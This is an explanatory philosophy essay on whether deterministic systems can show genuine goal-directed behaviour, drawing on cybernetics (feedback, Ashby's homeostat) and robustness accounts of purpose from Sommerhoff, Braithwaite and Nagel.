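# Whether deterministic systems can exhibit genuine goal-directed behaviour

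## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour aimed at an end. An acorn grows towards being an oak, a lion runs to catch a gazelle, and a thermostat switches a heater on and off to keep a room at twenty degrees. Philosophers call the study of such ends teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. Behaviour can be aimed at an end without reaching it. Most acorns never become oaks, and most of a lion's chases fail. The chance of failure seems to be part of why "aim" and "try" are the right words, since a lion that caught every gazelle would not need to try.

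A deterministic system is one whose state at one time, together with its laws, fixes its state at every later time. If the lion is part of such a system, earlier states had settled the outcome of the chase before it stood up, which seems to leave it nothing to try for. *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023), the source of the acorn and lion examples, describes a tension between a determined world and the freedom that pursuing goals seems to need. Can a deterministic system nonetheless have genuine goals, and if so, does it need disturbances from outside to have them?

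### Determinism and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as a claim about a whole world. A world is deterministic if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes everything that happens afterwards. "Fixes" means that a full description of the state at that time and a full statement of the laws together logically entail every later state. Determinism differs from fate because a fated event happens whatever anyone does, whereas a determined event happens through what precedes it, which can include an animal's own actions, such as a lion's running.

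Babcock and McShea distinguish determinism from three doctrines that often accompany it. Materialism is the view that whatever exists is physical or depends on the physical. Mechanism holds that the world consists of mechanisms, organised parts whose activities produce the phenomena we see. Reductionism adds that a single level of causes suffices for everything, so that particle physics could in principle explain economics. Determinism neither entails nor follows from any of these. For example, a purely physical world could contain irreducible chance, and a world of immaterial souls could be governed by deterministic laws. Babcock and McShea accept materialism, assume determinism for the sake of argument, and do without mechanism and reductionism. They suspect that many people move from "everything is physical" to "everything is determined" without noticing.

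### A map of four states

The simplest deterministic system is a list of states, each with exactly one next state. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built much of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) on such lists. He called anything that behaves like one a determinate machine, and stressed that the definition concerns how a thing behaves, not what it is made of. One of his examples is a heavy iron frame with beads hung in it on springs. The beads follow the same path every time they are released from the same position.

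Take a system with four states and these arrows:

1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 3, 4 → 4

If the system starts in state 1, it moves to 2, then to 3, and stays there. State 3 is an attractor, a state or set of states that a system approaches and then stays in. Its basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to it, consists of 1, 2 and 3. Ashby compared such a diagram to a map of a country's drainage, which shows the region where a drop of water will end up. State 4 also leads only to itself, but no other state leads there, so its basin contains only state 4, and one might hesitate to say that the system ever "approaches" it.

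A reversible system is a deterministic system in which each state also has exactly one predecessor. The four-state map is not reversible, because 3 has two predecessors (2 and 3 itself) and 1 has none. Anyone who finds the system in state 3 can't tell whether it has just arrived or has always been there. If 3 led to 1 instead of to itself, the map would be reversible, and the system would either cycle through 1, 2 and 3 for ever or stay in 4. Different starting states would no longer converge, because no two states would lead to the same next state. Many physical theories, if they are deterministic at all, are deterministic in both directions, according to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. In a world described by such a theory, apparent settling down needs a different explanation, which physicists look for in entropy.

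Coarse-graining means grouping a system's detailed states into classes and treating each class as one state. Suppose an observer can't tell state 1 from state 2 and calls both "early". The original system sometimes goes from "early" to "early" again and sometimes to 3. So the coarse description allows two futures where the detailed one allows only one, though the system itself hasn't changed.

A closed system is one that nothing outside it acts on. (Ashby used "closed" to mean that no transition leads to a state outside the list, and called a system left alone a machine "in isolation".) In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on determinism, a woman called Mary notices a bright blue star one night and decides to stay outside a little longer. The light came from Sirius and had entered the solar system only a day before. A complete description of the solar system one month earlier would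 therefore have left out something that her decision depended on. However strict the laws are, the state of one part of the world doesn't fix that part's future while anything outside can affect it.

### The Game of Life

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by one local rule in discrete time steps. The best known is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. Each square of a flat grid is either live or dead, and each has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At every step:

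- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live;
- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live;
- every other cell is dead at the next step.

A row of three live cells illustrates the rule. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. Each end cell has only one and dies. The cells directly above and below the middle each have three live neighbours and become live. The row has become a column, and one step later it turns back into a row.

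The rule gives one result for every arrangement of neighbours, so the grid is deterministic. It isn't reversible, because an empty grid could have been empty a step earlier or had a single live cell that died. The grid as a whole is also closed. Each cell's next state depends only on cells of the grid, and an endless grid has no edge through which anything could enter. If someone at a keyboard flips a cell, they act on the grid from outside, and its earlier state no longer determines what follows.

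A patch of the grid differs from the whole because live cells can spread into it from outside, by at most one cell per step. Predicting the patch's state after fifty steps therefore requires knowing the current state of both the patch and a border fifty cells wide around it. Mary's starlight posed the same problem. A memo titled *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975) proposed the game as a simplified model of the whole world. The game is useful here for the same reason, since all its laws are known and nothing exists outside its world.

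Knowing every law doesn't make such a world predictable. With a suitable starting pattern, Life can carry out any computation that a universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can. It follows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* explains, that no general procedure can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Often the only way to learn what a pattern does is to run it. The philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism by predictability, but Life is deterministic without being generally predictable, and parts of an indeterministic world could be highly predictable. So a pattern that surprises its observers doesn't thereby show that the rule allowed more than one outcome.

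### Goals, functions and intentions

People use "purpose" for at least three things that need separate names, including goals and functions. A goal belongs to a whole system, while a function is what a part is for. In a thermostat, an example from Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), the function of the bimetallic strip is to gauge temperature, and the goal of the whole device is a certain room temperature. Functions can go unfulfilled, and Tugby uses this to answer the old objection that teleology requires future events to cause present ones. A knife that never cuts anything is still for cutting, even though there is no future cutting to cause anything.

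The remaining term is conscious intention. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) points out that when a person walks to the refrigerator with food in mind, that thought is one of the causes of the walk, so an explanation that left it out would be incomplete. Biologists mostly leave such planning out of their explanations but still talk about functions and goals. For example, the function of a donkey curling back its top lip is to expose an organ that senses pheromones in the air, though the donkey need not know this. Scientists can explain why a river reaches the sea without mentioning any purpose. The disputed cases lie between the river and the walk to the refrigerator. If goals required conscious intention, acorns and thermostats would not have them, and the question would become one about consciousness.

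### What "genuine" could mean

One requirement for genuine goal-directed behaviour is that the goal be in the system and not only in an observer's description of it. Researchers on cellular automata have a similar dispute about computation. An automaton's rule mentions only cells and their neighbours, so many of these researchers say that any computation it performs is "in the eye of the beholder". James Crutchfield, who studies how automata process information, disagrees. He argues that an algorithm can pick out certain moving patterns without human judgement, and that these patterns carry signals that matter within the automaton itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cellular automata accepts much of his argument, but cautions that a pattern anyone can detect objectively may still be nothing over and above the cells. Goals might likewise be detectable by any observer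 without being anything over and above the parts of the system.

Someone else may accept that a device's workings contain a goal and still object that the goal isn't *the system's own*. A thermostat's strip and heater hold a room at twenty degrees, but the householder chose that temperature and the manufacturer designed the device. An acorn is different because nobody chose a goal for it.

The puzzle began with the requirement that the system pursue its goal with *a real possibility of doing otherwise or failing*. Doing otherwise and failing are different, as the four-state map shows. If the goal is to reach state 3, failure is possible because a system that starts in state 4 never gets there. But that system can't do otherwise, because it can only stay in state 4. The requirement could mean only that different starting states lead to different outcomes, which can happen in a deterministic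 world, or that a single state has more than one possible future, which determinism rules out by definition.

A system can meet one of these demands and fail another. A thermostat, for example, plausibly meets the demand that its goal be in the system but fails the demand that the goal be its own. Determinism bears directly only on whether the system could do otherwise or fail. Doubts about whether the goal really comes from an observer or a designer would be just as pressing in a world full of chance. So the argument that a thermostat has no goal of its own because someone built it isn't an argument from determinism, even if the thermostat is deterministic.

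### Outside disturbances, internal disturbances and varied starts

Many tests for goals involve knocking a system off course to see whether it comes back, and writers use "perturbation" loosely for what does the knocking. An outside disturbance is a change made to a system by something beyond its boundary. Ashby gave this an exact form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Let *T* be one step of the system's own behaviour, let *a* be a state that *T* leaves unchanged, and let *D* be a displacement. Then *a* is stable under *D* if the system, once displaced and left to itself, ends up back at *a*:

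lim *T*ⁿ*D*(*a*) = *a* as *n* → ∞

On the four-state map, a push from 3 to 1 passes this test because the system returns to 3 in two steps. A push from 3 to 4 fails because the system then stays in 4. A state is therefore stable only under a stated set of displacements. Ashby's example is a pencil standing on its flat end, which may recover from a tilt of one degree but fall over at five. Neither of the pushes from 3 corresponds to an arrow on the map, so something outside the map has to cause them.

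An internal disturbance is a change that one part of a closed system makes to another part. The four-state map can't have one, because its states have no parts. In Life, stray live cells left over from earlier events can run into a stable pattern and break it. This collision is an outside disturbance if we draw the boundary around the pattern, but if we draw it around the whole grid, the collision is one more application of the rule, already determined by the starting state.

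A varied start is a different initial state of the same system, considered as a possibility and not caused by anything. It begins a second history, which may never happen, so comparing a run from state 1 with a run from state 2 means comparing two histories, and nobody moves the system in either. A push, by contrast, is an event within one history. The later states don't show which occurred, because a system pushed from 3 to 1 then goes through the same states as a system that starts in 1.

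The difference matters greatly for a closed world, because nothing outside can disturb it. If having a goal requires recovering from outside disturbances that actually occur, a closed world as a whole has no goals, though organisms or patterns inside it might. If reaching the same outcome from different starting states is enough, the whole could have a goal, but only because of what would have happened from starting states that never occurred.

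The main accounts of purpose use different terms from this vocabulary. On feedback accounts, a system has a goal when it corrects its behaviour according to the gap between its present state and the end. On robustness accounts, a system has a goal when it reaches the same end from many starting states (plasticity) and after disturbances (persistence). Function accounts begin with what the parts are for, but disagree about what determines this. On the selected-effect account, a trait's function is the effect for which its ancestors were selected. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* notes that a trait therefore has no function until selection has acted on it over generations. On the organisational account, a part's function is what it currently contributes to a system that maintains itself and, through that, the part. Tugby instead explains a part's function as its contribution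 to a goal of the system, which means that goals have to be explained before functions.

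## The homing torpedo and Ashby's homeostat: purpose as feedback

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so the device had to forecast the aircraft's position from its path so far. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that became central to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In that essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that some machines are purposeful in the same sense as animals, and used feedback to explain how.

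### The classification of 1943

Their method leaves out an object's internal structure. It considers only output, meaning any change the object makes in its surroundings, and input, meaning any outside event that changes the object. "Behaviour" is then any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. That covers almost everything, so they divided it in steps:

1. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird, which only controls energy that remains outside it.
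2. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event.
3. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if signals from the goal modify what the object does while it is doing it. This is feedback.
4. Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object moves towards the place where its goal is going to be. A cat runs to where a mouse is heading, whereas an amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to.
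5. Prediction comes in orders. The cat foresees one path, but a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee two, the target's and the stone's.

Rosenblueth and colleagues called some machines "intrinsically purposeful", such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. Other machines don't qualify. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement has no final condition that it works towards, and anyone can fire a gun at random. They admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague, but kept it because voluntary action seemed to require it. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose of bringing it to the mouth, and doesn't command particular muscles to contract by particular amounts.

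Engineers use "feedback" in two senses. In positive feedback, part of a device's output returns as input with the same sign and adds to the original input, as in some amplifiers. In negative feedback, the difference between the device's present state and its goal controls the output, which restrains movements that would overshoot. This section concerns only negative feedback. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for negative feedback. The strike can be purposeful because the snake receives signals from the frog beforehand, but no signal from the frog can redirect the strike once it has begun.

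### One correction of a torpedo

A homing torpedo can steer using a microphone on each side of its nose. If a ship lies to the right, its propellers sound louder in the right microphone. A circuit subtracts one signal from the other, and the difference drives a motor that turns the rudder to the right. As the torpedo turns toward the ship, the two signals become equal, the difference falls to zero and the rudder straightens. This difference is the error signal, which represents the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the ship.

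A simple model shows what repeated corrections do. Let *e*ₙ be that angle before correction number *n*, and suppose that each correction turns the torpedo by *g* times the angle:

*e*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *g*)*e*ₙ

With *g* = 0.5, an error of 20° shrinks to 10°, then 5°, then 2.5°. Each turn depends only on the error at that moment, not on the later collision with the ship. With *g* = 2.5, the torpedo still steers by its target, but it turns too far. An error of 20° on one side becomes 30° on the other, then 45° back on the first side, and the torpedo misses. The error shrinks only if *g* lies between 0 and 2.

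Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same growing swings in a machine that steers towards a light. They compared these swings with the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordination. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

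A moving ship is a source of disturbance outside the torpedo. Suppose the ship's motion adds 4° to the error between corrections. With *g* = 0.5, the error settles at 8°, because each correction halves it to 4° and the ship's motion then adds 4° back. The torpedo keeps correcting but still lags, because it responds only to where the ship is now. Prediction can remove the lag, which is the advantage the cat has over the amoeba.

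### What the essay claims about determinism

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that "teleology is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology". They added that teleological and non-teleological systems are both deterministic wherever determinism applies. Earlier philosophers had thought purpose conflicted with determinism because they tied purpose to final causes, which critics took to be causes that come later than their effects. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought scientists were right to reject such causes but should have kept the idea of purpose.

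If "teleological" means "controlled by the error of the reaction", a deterministic device can be teleological, and the torpedo is one. But Rosenblueth and colleagues offered no argument that error control is all there is to purpose, and they put causality and determinism outside the scope of their essay. Someone who thinks that trying to reach a goal requires more than one possible future can accept everything they say about the torpedo and still deny that it is trying. The essay does show that behaviour can depend on a goal in a definite, testable way without the future acting on the past.

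### Taylor's objections and the empty mousehole

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in two papers of 1950 that the essay's definition of purposeful behaviour is far too broad, because almost any process ends in some definite relation to something else. If a clock's spring runs down at midnight, for example, the clock has reached a final condition that correlates in time with the end of the day. An observer who chooses to interpret this condition as the clock's goal can classify the clock as purposeful after all.

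Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that if science is to use the notion of purpose, it must be recognisable from the act, not from what the actor is made of. Anyone who grants purposes to animals must then grant them to machines that behave in the same way. This fairly answers someone who thinks metal can't have purposes, but it doesn't stop a clock from counting as purposeful. The narrower definition of teleological behaviour does exclude the clock, because no signal from its supposed goal, midnight, changes how it runs. Taylor's objection therefore succeeds against "purposeful", which depends entirely on how one may interpret the behaviour, but is much weaker against "controlled by error".

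Taylor also made a complaint that bears more closely on determinism, which was that ordinary causes already account for the behaviour, so talk of purpose is superfluous. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) identifies this contention as the root of the dispute. Each turn in the torpedo model follows from the present error alone, which seems to support him. But the model describes *how* the torpedo pursues the ship, and it would be odd to conclude from this that it doesn't pursue it. Naming the goal can also tell us something that a list of movements leaves out. The paper reports Gerd Sommerhoff's observation that a rat which has learned its way through a maze to a food box will swim to the box if someone floods the maze. Swimming and running use different movements, and only the destination stays the same. Determinists need not be reductionists, and Taylor's objection has force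 mainly for those who are.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the most damaging objection in his 1959 essay *Thoughts on Teleology*. Suppose a cat crouches at an empty mousehole, waiting to catch a mouse. There is no mouse to send the cat signals or to stand in any correlation with it, so by the 1943 definition the cat's behaviour has no goal, or else has the wrong one, such as the hole. A torpedo that steers towards a noisy decoy raises a similar problem. The decoy supplies all the signals, so the definition makes the decoy the torpedo's goal, and we can no longer say that the torpedo has been fooled.

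One possible solution is to treat the goal as a state instead of an object. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes goal-directedness as the suppression of deviations from a fixed goal state. A thermostat set to twenty degrees has that goal even in a room that never gets above fifteen, because the setting is in the device. Likewise, something inside the cat, perhaps formed by its past encounters with mice, could determine what it is waiting for. This seems the right repair, but it requires looking inside the cat, and the 1943 method excluded internal structure. Scheffler's problem therefore defeats the original definition but leaves room for a feedback account that places the goal state inside the system.

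### A machine that finds its own connections

The torpedo's corrections work because an engineer connected its parts correctly. If someone swaps the leads of the two microphones, the torpedo turns away from the ship, and it turns harder as the error grows. Animals often have to find the right connections themselves. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, gave the example of a kitten that, on first meeting a fire, may walk almost into it, spit at it or stalk it, but later learns to sit at a comfortable distance. Someone who sees an object too far to the right under a compound microscope has to push the slide further right to centre it, and beginners are clumsy at this for a few days before they manage it. Ashby wanted to know how a brain could improve in this way if it is a machine.

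Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate his answer. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. When a magnet swings away from its central position, its unit sends out a current proportional to the swing. This current passes through coils in the other three units and pushes on their magnets. One setting determines the direction of each incoming current through the coil, and another determines how much of it gets through. With some combinations of settings the magnets return to the centre after a push, while with others they accelerate away from it.

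Ashby then added a stepping switch to each unit. Each switch has twenty-five positions, and each position has its own values for the unit's settings, taken from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. If a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and its unit's switch steps from one position to the next until the magnet comes back inside that limit.

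The magnets' angles correspond to what Ashby called essential variables. In an animal, these are quantities such as temperature, blood pressure and pulse rate, which have to stay within limits. A homeostat has two levels of feedback. The currents between the magnets correct small deviations if the settings are good. If the settings are not good, the magnets pass their limits and the switches change the settings. Ashby called a system like this *ultrastable*.

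### A run to stability

In one of his recorded runs Ashby used two units. He controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and unit 1's stepping switch controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. It went as follows:

- At the start the settings happened to suit each other. Ashby pushed magnet 2 upwards on the recording, magnet 1 moved upwards too, and both came back to the centre.
- He then reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2. Each magnet's deviation now increased the other's, and both ran past their limits.
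- The switch in unit 1 stepped once, and its new position happened to give stability. When Ashby pushed magnet 2 upwards again, magnet 1 moved *downwards*. The switch had reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, which compensated for the reversal he had made by hand.
- He reversed his own connection once more. This time the switch took three steps to find a setting that worked.

In a loop of two links, a deviation comes back with its sign reversed if exactly one link reverses it. When Ashby reversed one link, the other had to reverse too, and the switch kept stepping until it did. His last reversal restored the original connection, but the switch moved on to new positions rather than returning to the one that had worked before. The homeostat keeps a setting only while it holds the magnets within their limits, and it stores no record of settings that worked earlier.

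The machine also coped with changes that nobody had thought of when designing it. When Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together, the system became unstable. The switches changed settings until the system was stable with the fibre in place. When he gently removed the fibre, the system became unstable again.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connects the pilot to the ailerons in reverse, it makes every roll worse and never stops doing so. A homeostat with a gyroscope would make the same mistake only until the roll passed a set limit, and would then search for other settings. Ashby made this comparison in principle and did not fly such a device, which would need enough altitude for the plane to roll steeply before the settings changed.

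The search also becomes slow in large systems if every part has to succeed at once. If each of twenty parts has an even chance of a good setting at every trial, all twenty succeed together about once in a million trials. If each part can hold its own good setting while the rest keep searching, a handful of trials is usually enough. Ashby devoted several later chapters of *Design for a Brain* to this difficulty, and concluded that adaptation in a large system requires parts that can stay constant for a time.

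### Trial and error without chance

The homeostat is deterministic, although its search looks random. Ashby pointed out that eight numbers, the angles of the four magnets and the positions of the four switches, are enough to determine its behaviour. He built the random numbers into the machine, and it draws no new ones while it runs. If it started again with the same eight values and received the same treatment, it would try the same settings in the same order. Trial and error therefore requires a system to try various settings and keep those that work, but does not require that it could have tried others from the same state.

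But to someone who watches only the magnets, the machine seems to change its own rule, because the same four angles can lead to one movement today and another tomorrow. Ashby (1947), in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, used this to argue that a system can be strictly determinate and still reorganise itself. Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, was stricter about the wording and denied that any machine changes its own organisation, if "organisation" means the rule that takes each state to the next. Once the switches count as part of the state, the rule for all eight variables never changes. Only a part of a larger whole can appear to reorganise itself, because the rest of the whole changes the conditions under which it works. Jeffrey Goldstein reached the same conclusion in his introduction to a reprint of the 1962 paper, attributing the homeostat's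 reorganisation to the randomised settings at its upper level rather than to any inner tendency towards autonomous change.

The homeostat has a better claim than the torpedo to a goal of its own, since nobody tells it which settings to use. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) goes further and treats essential variables as a source of purpose intrinsic to a system, because crossing a limit triggers reorganisation from within. This is persuasive for a fungus or a kitten, which dies if certain quantities leave their range. It is less so for the homeostat, because a magnet at 60° does the machine no harm, and Ashby chose the limits that determine what it seeks. If he had wired the relays to close when the magnets were near the *centre*, the same machinery would have searched for settings that kept them away from it.

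### Organism and environment in one box

In the two-unit run one can call unit 1 the organism and unit 2 its environment. A push on magnet 2 is then a change in the environment, and unit 1 responds to it. If we draw the boundary round both units, a current from unit 2 that deflects magnet 1 is an internal disturbance. As a step of the whole system, with *x* for the state of unit 1 and *y* for the state of unit 2:

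*x*ₙ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ)
*y*ₙ₊₁ = *h*(*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ)

Unit 1's next state depends on the present value of *y*, regardless of whether a hand or earlier states of the two units moved magnet 2.

The homeostat was not a closed system in Ashby's own runs, because he pushed the magnets and reversed the connections himself. But suppose someone seals it in a box with its batteries and a clockwork arm that pushes a magnet or reverses a connection at set times. If nothing outside acts on the box, its contents form a closed deterministic system. Unit 1 will still lose its stability, search for new settings and become stable again, as it did in Ashby's runs. So if having a goal requires only recovery from disturbances, part of a closed deterministic system can have one, even when nothing outside disturbs the system.

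Closing the box does restrict what happens in it, because the clockwork delivers only the pushes that its starting state fixes. The claim that unit 1 would also have recovered from a harder push is about a different starting state, one in which the arm was wound or set differently.

It also matters whether the labels "organism" and "environment" reflect a difference in the machine. In the two-unit run, there is reason to call unit 1 the organism because it has a working switch that changes its settings when its magnet passes the limit, while unit 2 has only the connection that the experimenter controls. In the full homeostat, all four units have the same parts, so nothing in its construction makes unit 1 the organism rather than unit 3. The observer chooses how to divide them, and that choice also matters when entropy is considered. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing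 System*, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster concluded that only organisms and their environments taken together organise themselves. The homeostat with the glass fibre fits this description, since its new settings were good only in combination with the fibre.

### Does every isolated system develop organisms?

In 1962 Ashby extended this reasoning from one machine to all of them. He claimed that every isolated, determinate dynamic system that obeys unchanging laws will develop "organisms" adapted to their "environments". If he was right, goal-directed parts are something that deterministic worlds produce as a matter of course. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* preserves the core of the argument:

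1. Systems in general go to equilibrium.
2. Most of a system's states are not equilibria, so as it settles it passes from a larger number of states to a smaller one.
3. It thereby performs a selection, since it leaves some states and stays in others.

Ashby extended his account of selection to organisms. The states that remain are those that resist the changes the system's laws produce. If an observer divides what remains into a part and its surroundings, the part will be one that persists in those surroundings. Ashby called this adaptation.

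Ashby illustrated the idea with a computer whose stores contain digits. The computer repeatedly multiplies two digits and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. If the digits 3, 4, 5, 7 form a ring and each in turn is multiplied by its right-hand neighbour, the 3 becomes a 2 (3 × 4 = 12) and the 4 becomes a 0 (4 × 5 = 20). After one round the ring is 2, 0, 5, 4, and after a second it is 0, 0, 0, 0. Even digits replace odd ones because an even number times an odd number is even. Zeros then replace everything else because anything times zero is zero. In Ashby's terms, the zeros are the form best suited to survive in this world, although nothing outside it selected them.

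The first problem is the word "every". If the ring contains only the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, no zero ever appears, and the ring never settles into a fixed arrangement unless it started in one. The product's last digit and the multiplier together determine which of the four digits was there before, so different arrangements never merge. Within this set of digits the world is reversible, so, like the reversible version of the four-state map, it can't pass from many detailed states to few. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the corresponding point about physics in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Chaotic Hamiltonian systems, which obey the equations of frictionless mechanics, can pass through nearly all the states open to them without ever approaching an equilibrium. Shalizi still thinks that Ashby "really was on to something", and proposes to rework the theory with "attractor" in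 place of "equilibrium". That allows for systems that settle into a cycle, but a reversible system still has no way to settle.

Where states do merge, the selection is real but may be trivial. The original four-state map selects state 3 in exactly Ashby's sense, yet nobody would call state 3 an organism. Shalizi summarises Ashby's idea as the claim that any deterministic system eventually evolves its own sort of life and intelligence, "possibly in the zero degree". That qualification makes the claim easier to defend but much weaker. Principia Cybernetica Web makes a distinction that Ashby's argument omits. A merely stable system returns to equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed one has to act to maintain a state that would otherwise not last. The zeros are stable only in the first sense, since they remain zero under every multiplication without doing anything.

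A closed system that has settled completely has nothing left to disturb it. The zeros in the ring withstood encounters with other digits, but once only zeros remain, there is nothing left to test them. For organisms to go on adapting, part of the world must keep changing while other parts hold together. The 1960 edition of *Design for a Brain*, in a summary that *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quotes, includes this as a condition. *If* a system permits local equilibria, these will be subsystems that resist disruption from nearby events, and their parts will be coordinated in their defence. Forms that lead to further copies of themselves are especially resistant, and so are forms born with a mechanism that can learn.

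A later review, *Regulation in ecological systems*, adds a requirement from the systems theorist Francis Heylighen. To adapt to a changing environment, a system needs enough stable states to meet the disturbances it faces, but not so many that its evolution becomes chaotic. The homeostat has many settings to draw on, while the ring of digits that reaches zero has only one state left. The ring and the sealed homeostat are both deterministic, isolated and governed by unchanging laws, so those three conditions can't be what produces an organism that adapts.

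## The marble in a bowl: purpose as robustness

The rat that swims through its flooded maze and the homeostat that searches for new settings both still reach their usual outcome when the usual way of reaching it fails. Between 1950 and 1977, Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel treated this robustness as the mark of goal-directedness, whatever the system is made of. The main difficulty for their accounts is that a marble in a bowl also seems to count as goal-directed.

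### Sommerhoff and Braithwaite

Sommerhoff wanted an account that would cover people, organisms without intentions and machines, as Okasha explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) relies on a relation he called directive correlation. Suppose a falcon is chasing a pigeon and the pigeon swerves. The swerve affects both where the pigeon will be a second later and which way the falcon flies. Most combinations of position and course end in a miss. The falcon's course is directively correlated with the pigeon's position if the actual swerve leads to capture, and other swerves within some range would also have led to capture through different combinations of position and course.

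Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, points out that this definition is counterfactual, since it concerns what would have happened after swerves that the pigeon never made. Two different earlier states, each with exactly one future, are enough to satisfy it. The pigeon need not have been able to swerve differently from the same earlier state, so a deterministic world can contain directive correlation.

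Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) starts from the surroundings. Take a system that begins to behave in a certain way, and let *f* be a full set of the outside conditions that affect what happens next. Some of these sets lead to the end Γ and others don't. Braithwaite called the collection of those that do the *variancy*:

*V* = { *f* : the behaviour, under conditions *f*, ends in Γ }

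Behaviour is plastic if *V* has more than one member, and more plastic the larger *V* is. If we count all the surroundings as part of the system, only its starting state can vary, and the variancy becomes the basin of attraction of Γ.

### Nagel's conditions and the water in the blood

Nagel gave the idea its most careful form in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and revised it in *Teleology Revisited* (1977). In a slightly simplified version of Tugby's summary, let *S* be a system with parts *A*, *B* and *C*, whose states at any moment are *a*, *b* and *c*. Let *G* be a condition that *S* can be in, one that is distinctive of that kind of system and not an accident. Then *S* is "directively organised" towards *G* if the following hold:

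1. At time *t*₀ the system is in *G*, with its parts in states (*a*₀, *b*₀, *c*₀).
2. A change from *a*₀ to *a*₁ would take *S* out of *G* if *b* and *c* kept their values. Nagel called such a change a primary variation.
3. When the change happens, *b* and *c* change too, so that at a later time *t*₁ the state (*a*₁, *b*₁, *c*₁) is in *G* again, or the system is on its way there.
4. This is true for every *a*₁ within some range *K*.

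Another variable can represent the environment in the same way. On this account, goal-directedness comes in degrees because *K* can be wide or narrow.

Nagel's standard example was the water in mammals' blood, which stays at about 90%. In the simplified physiology that Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, takes over from him, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. Let *d* be the water that the blood gains each hour from drinking, less what it loses through sweat. Let *m* be the amount that the muscles release and *k* the amount that the kidneys remove. The blood's water then changes each hour by:

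*d* + *m* − *k*

In invented units, suppose that *d* = 0 and that *m* and *k* are both 2, so the level is steady. The animal then drinks enough to raise *d* to 3. If *m* and *k* stayed the same, the blood would gain three units an hour and soon leave the 90% range, which makes the drinking a primary variation. Instead, the muscles slow down to 1 and the kidneys speed up to 4, so the sum is zero again. The kidneys must work slightly harder than this for a while to remove the surplus that built up before the adjustment. The range *K* runs from the driest day to the heaviest drinking that the two organs can offset.

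### The marble passes too

If you push a marble from the bottom of a bowl three centimetres up the side, the push is a primary variation, because the marble would stay there if nothing else changed. But the force along the slope changes with the marble's position and brings it back. This happens whichever way you push the marble, as long as the push is too weak to send it over the rim. With *G* as "at rest at the bottom" and *K* as every distance up to the rim, the marble appears to meet all four conditions.

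The mathematics doesn't separate the marble from a regulator either. If the bowl contains syrup, the marble creeps back without overshooting, and its distance from the bottom shrinks by about the same fraction every second. The homing torpedo's error shrinks in the same way with each correction.

Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. One response is to accept them as goal-directed. Tugby wonders why we shouldn't say that the marble is goal-directed to a lower degree than a homing missile. Babcock and McShea, who hold that goal-directed things are guided by larger fields around them, also include very simple systems. Nagel objected that the concept would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. That isn't decisive, because a quantity can apply to everything and still vary in useful ways, as temperature does.

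A better objection, from Bedau, concerns malfunction. Suppose diseased kidneys keep the blood's water steady at 80%. They robustly maintain that level, so by Nagel's conditions it is their goal, but a doctor would say they are failing to keep the water at 90%. Degrees of robustness don't help, since the diseased kidneys may hold their level as firmly as healthy ones.

### Which variables must be independent?

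Nagel tried to exclude the marble by also requiring the variables to be independent, or "orthogonal". Within limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any values of the others at the same moment. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms on a steam engine that spread as the engine speeds up, reducing the flow of steam. If someone unhitches the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. But in the bowl, the laws of motion tie the force on the marble to its position.

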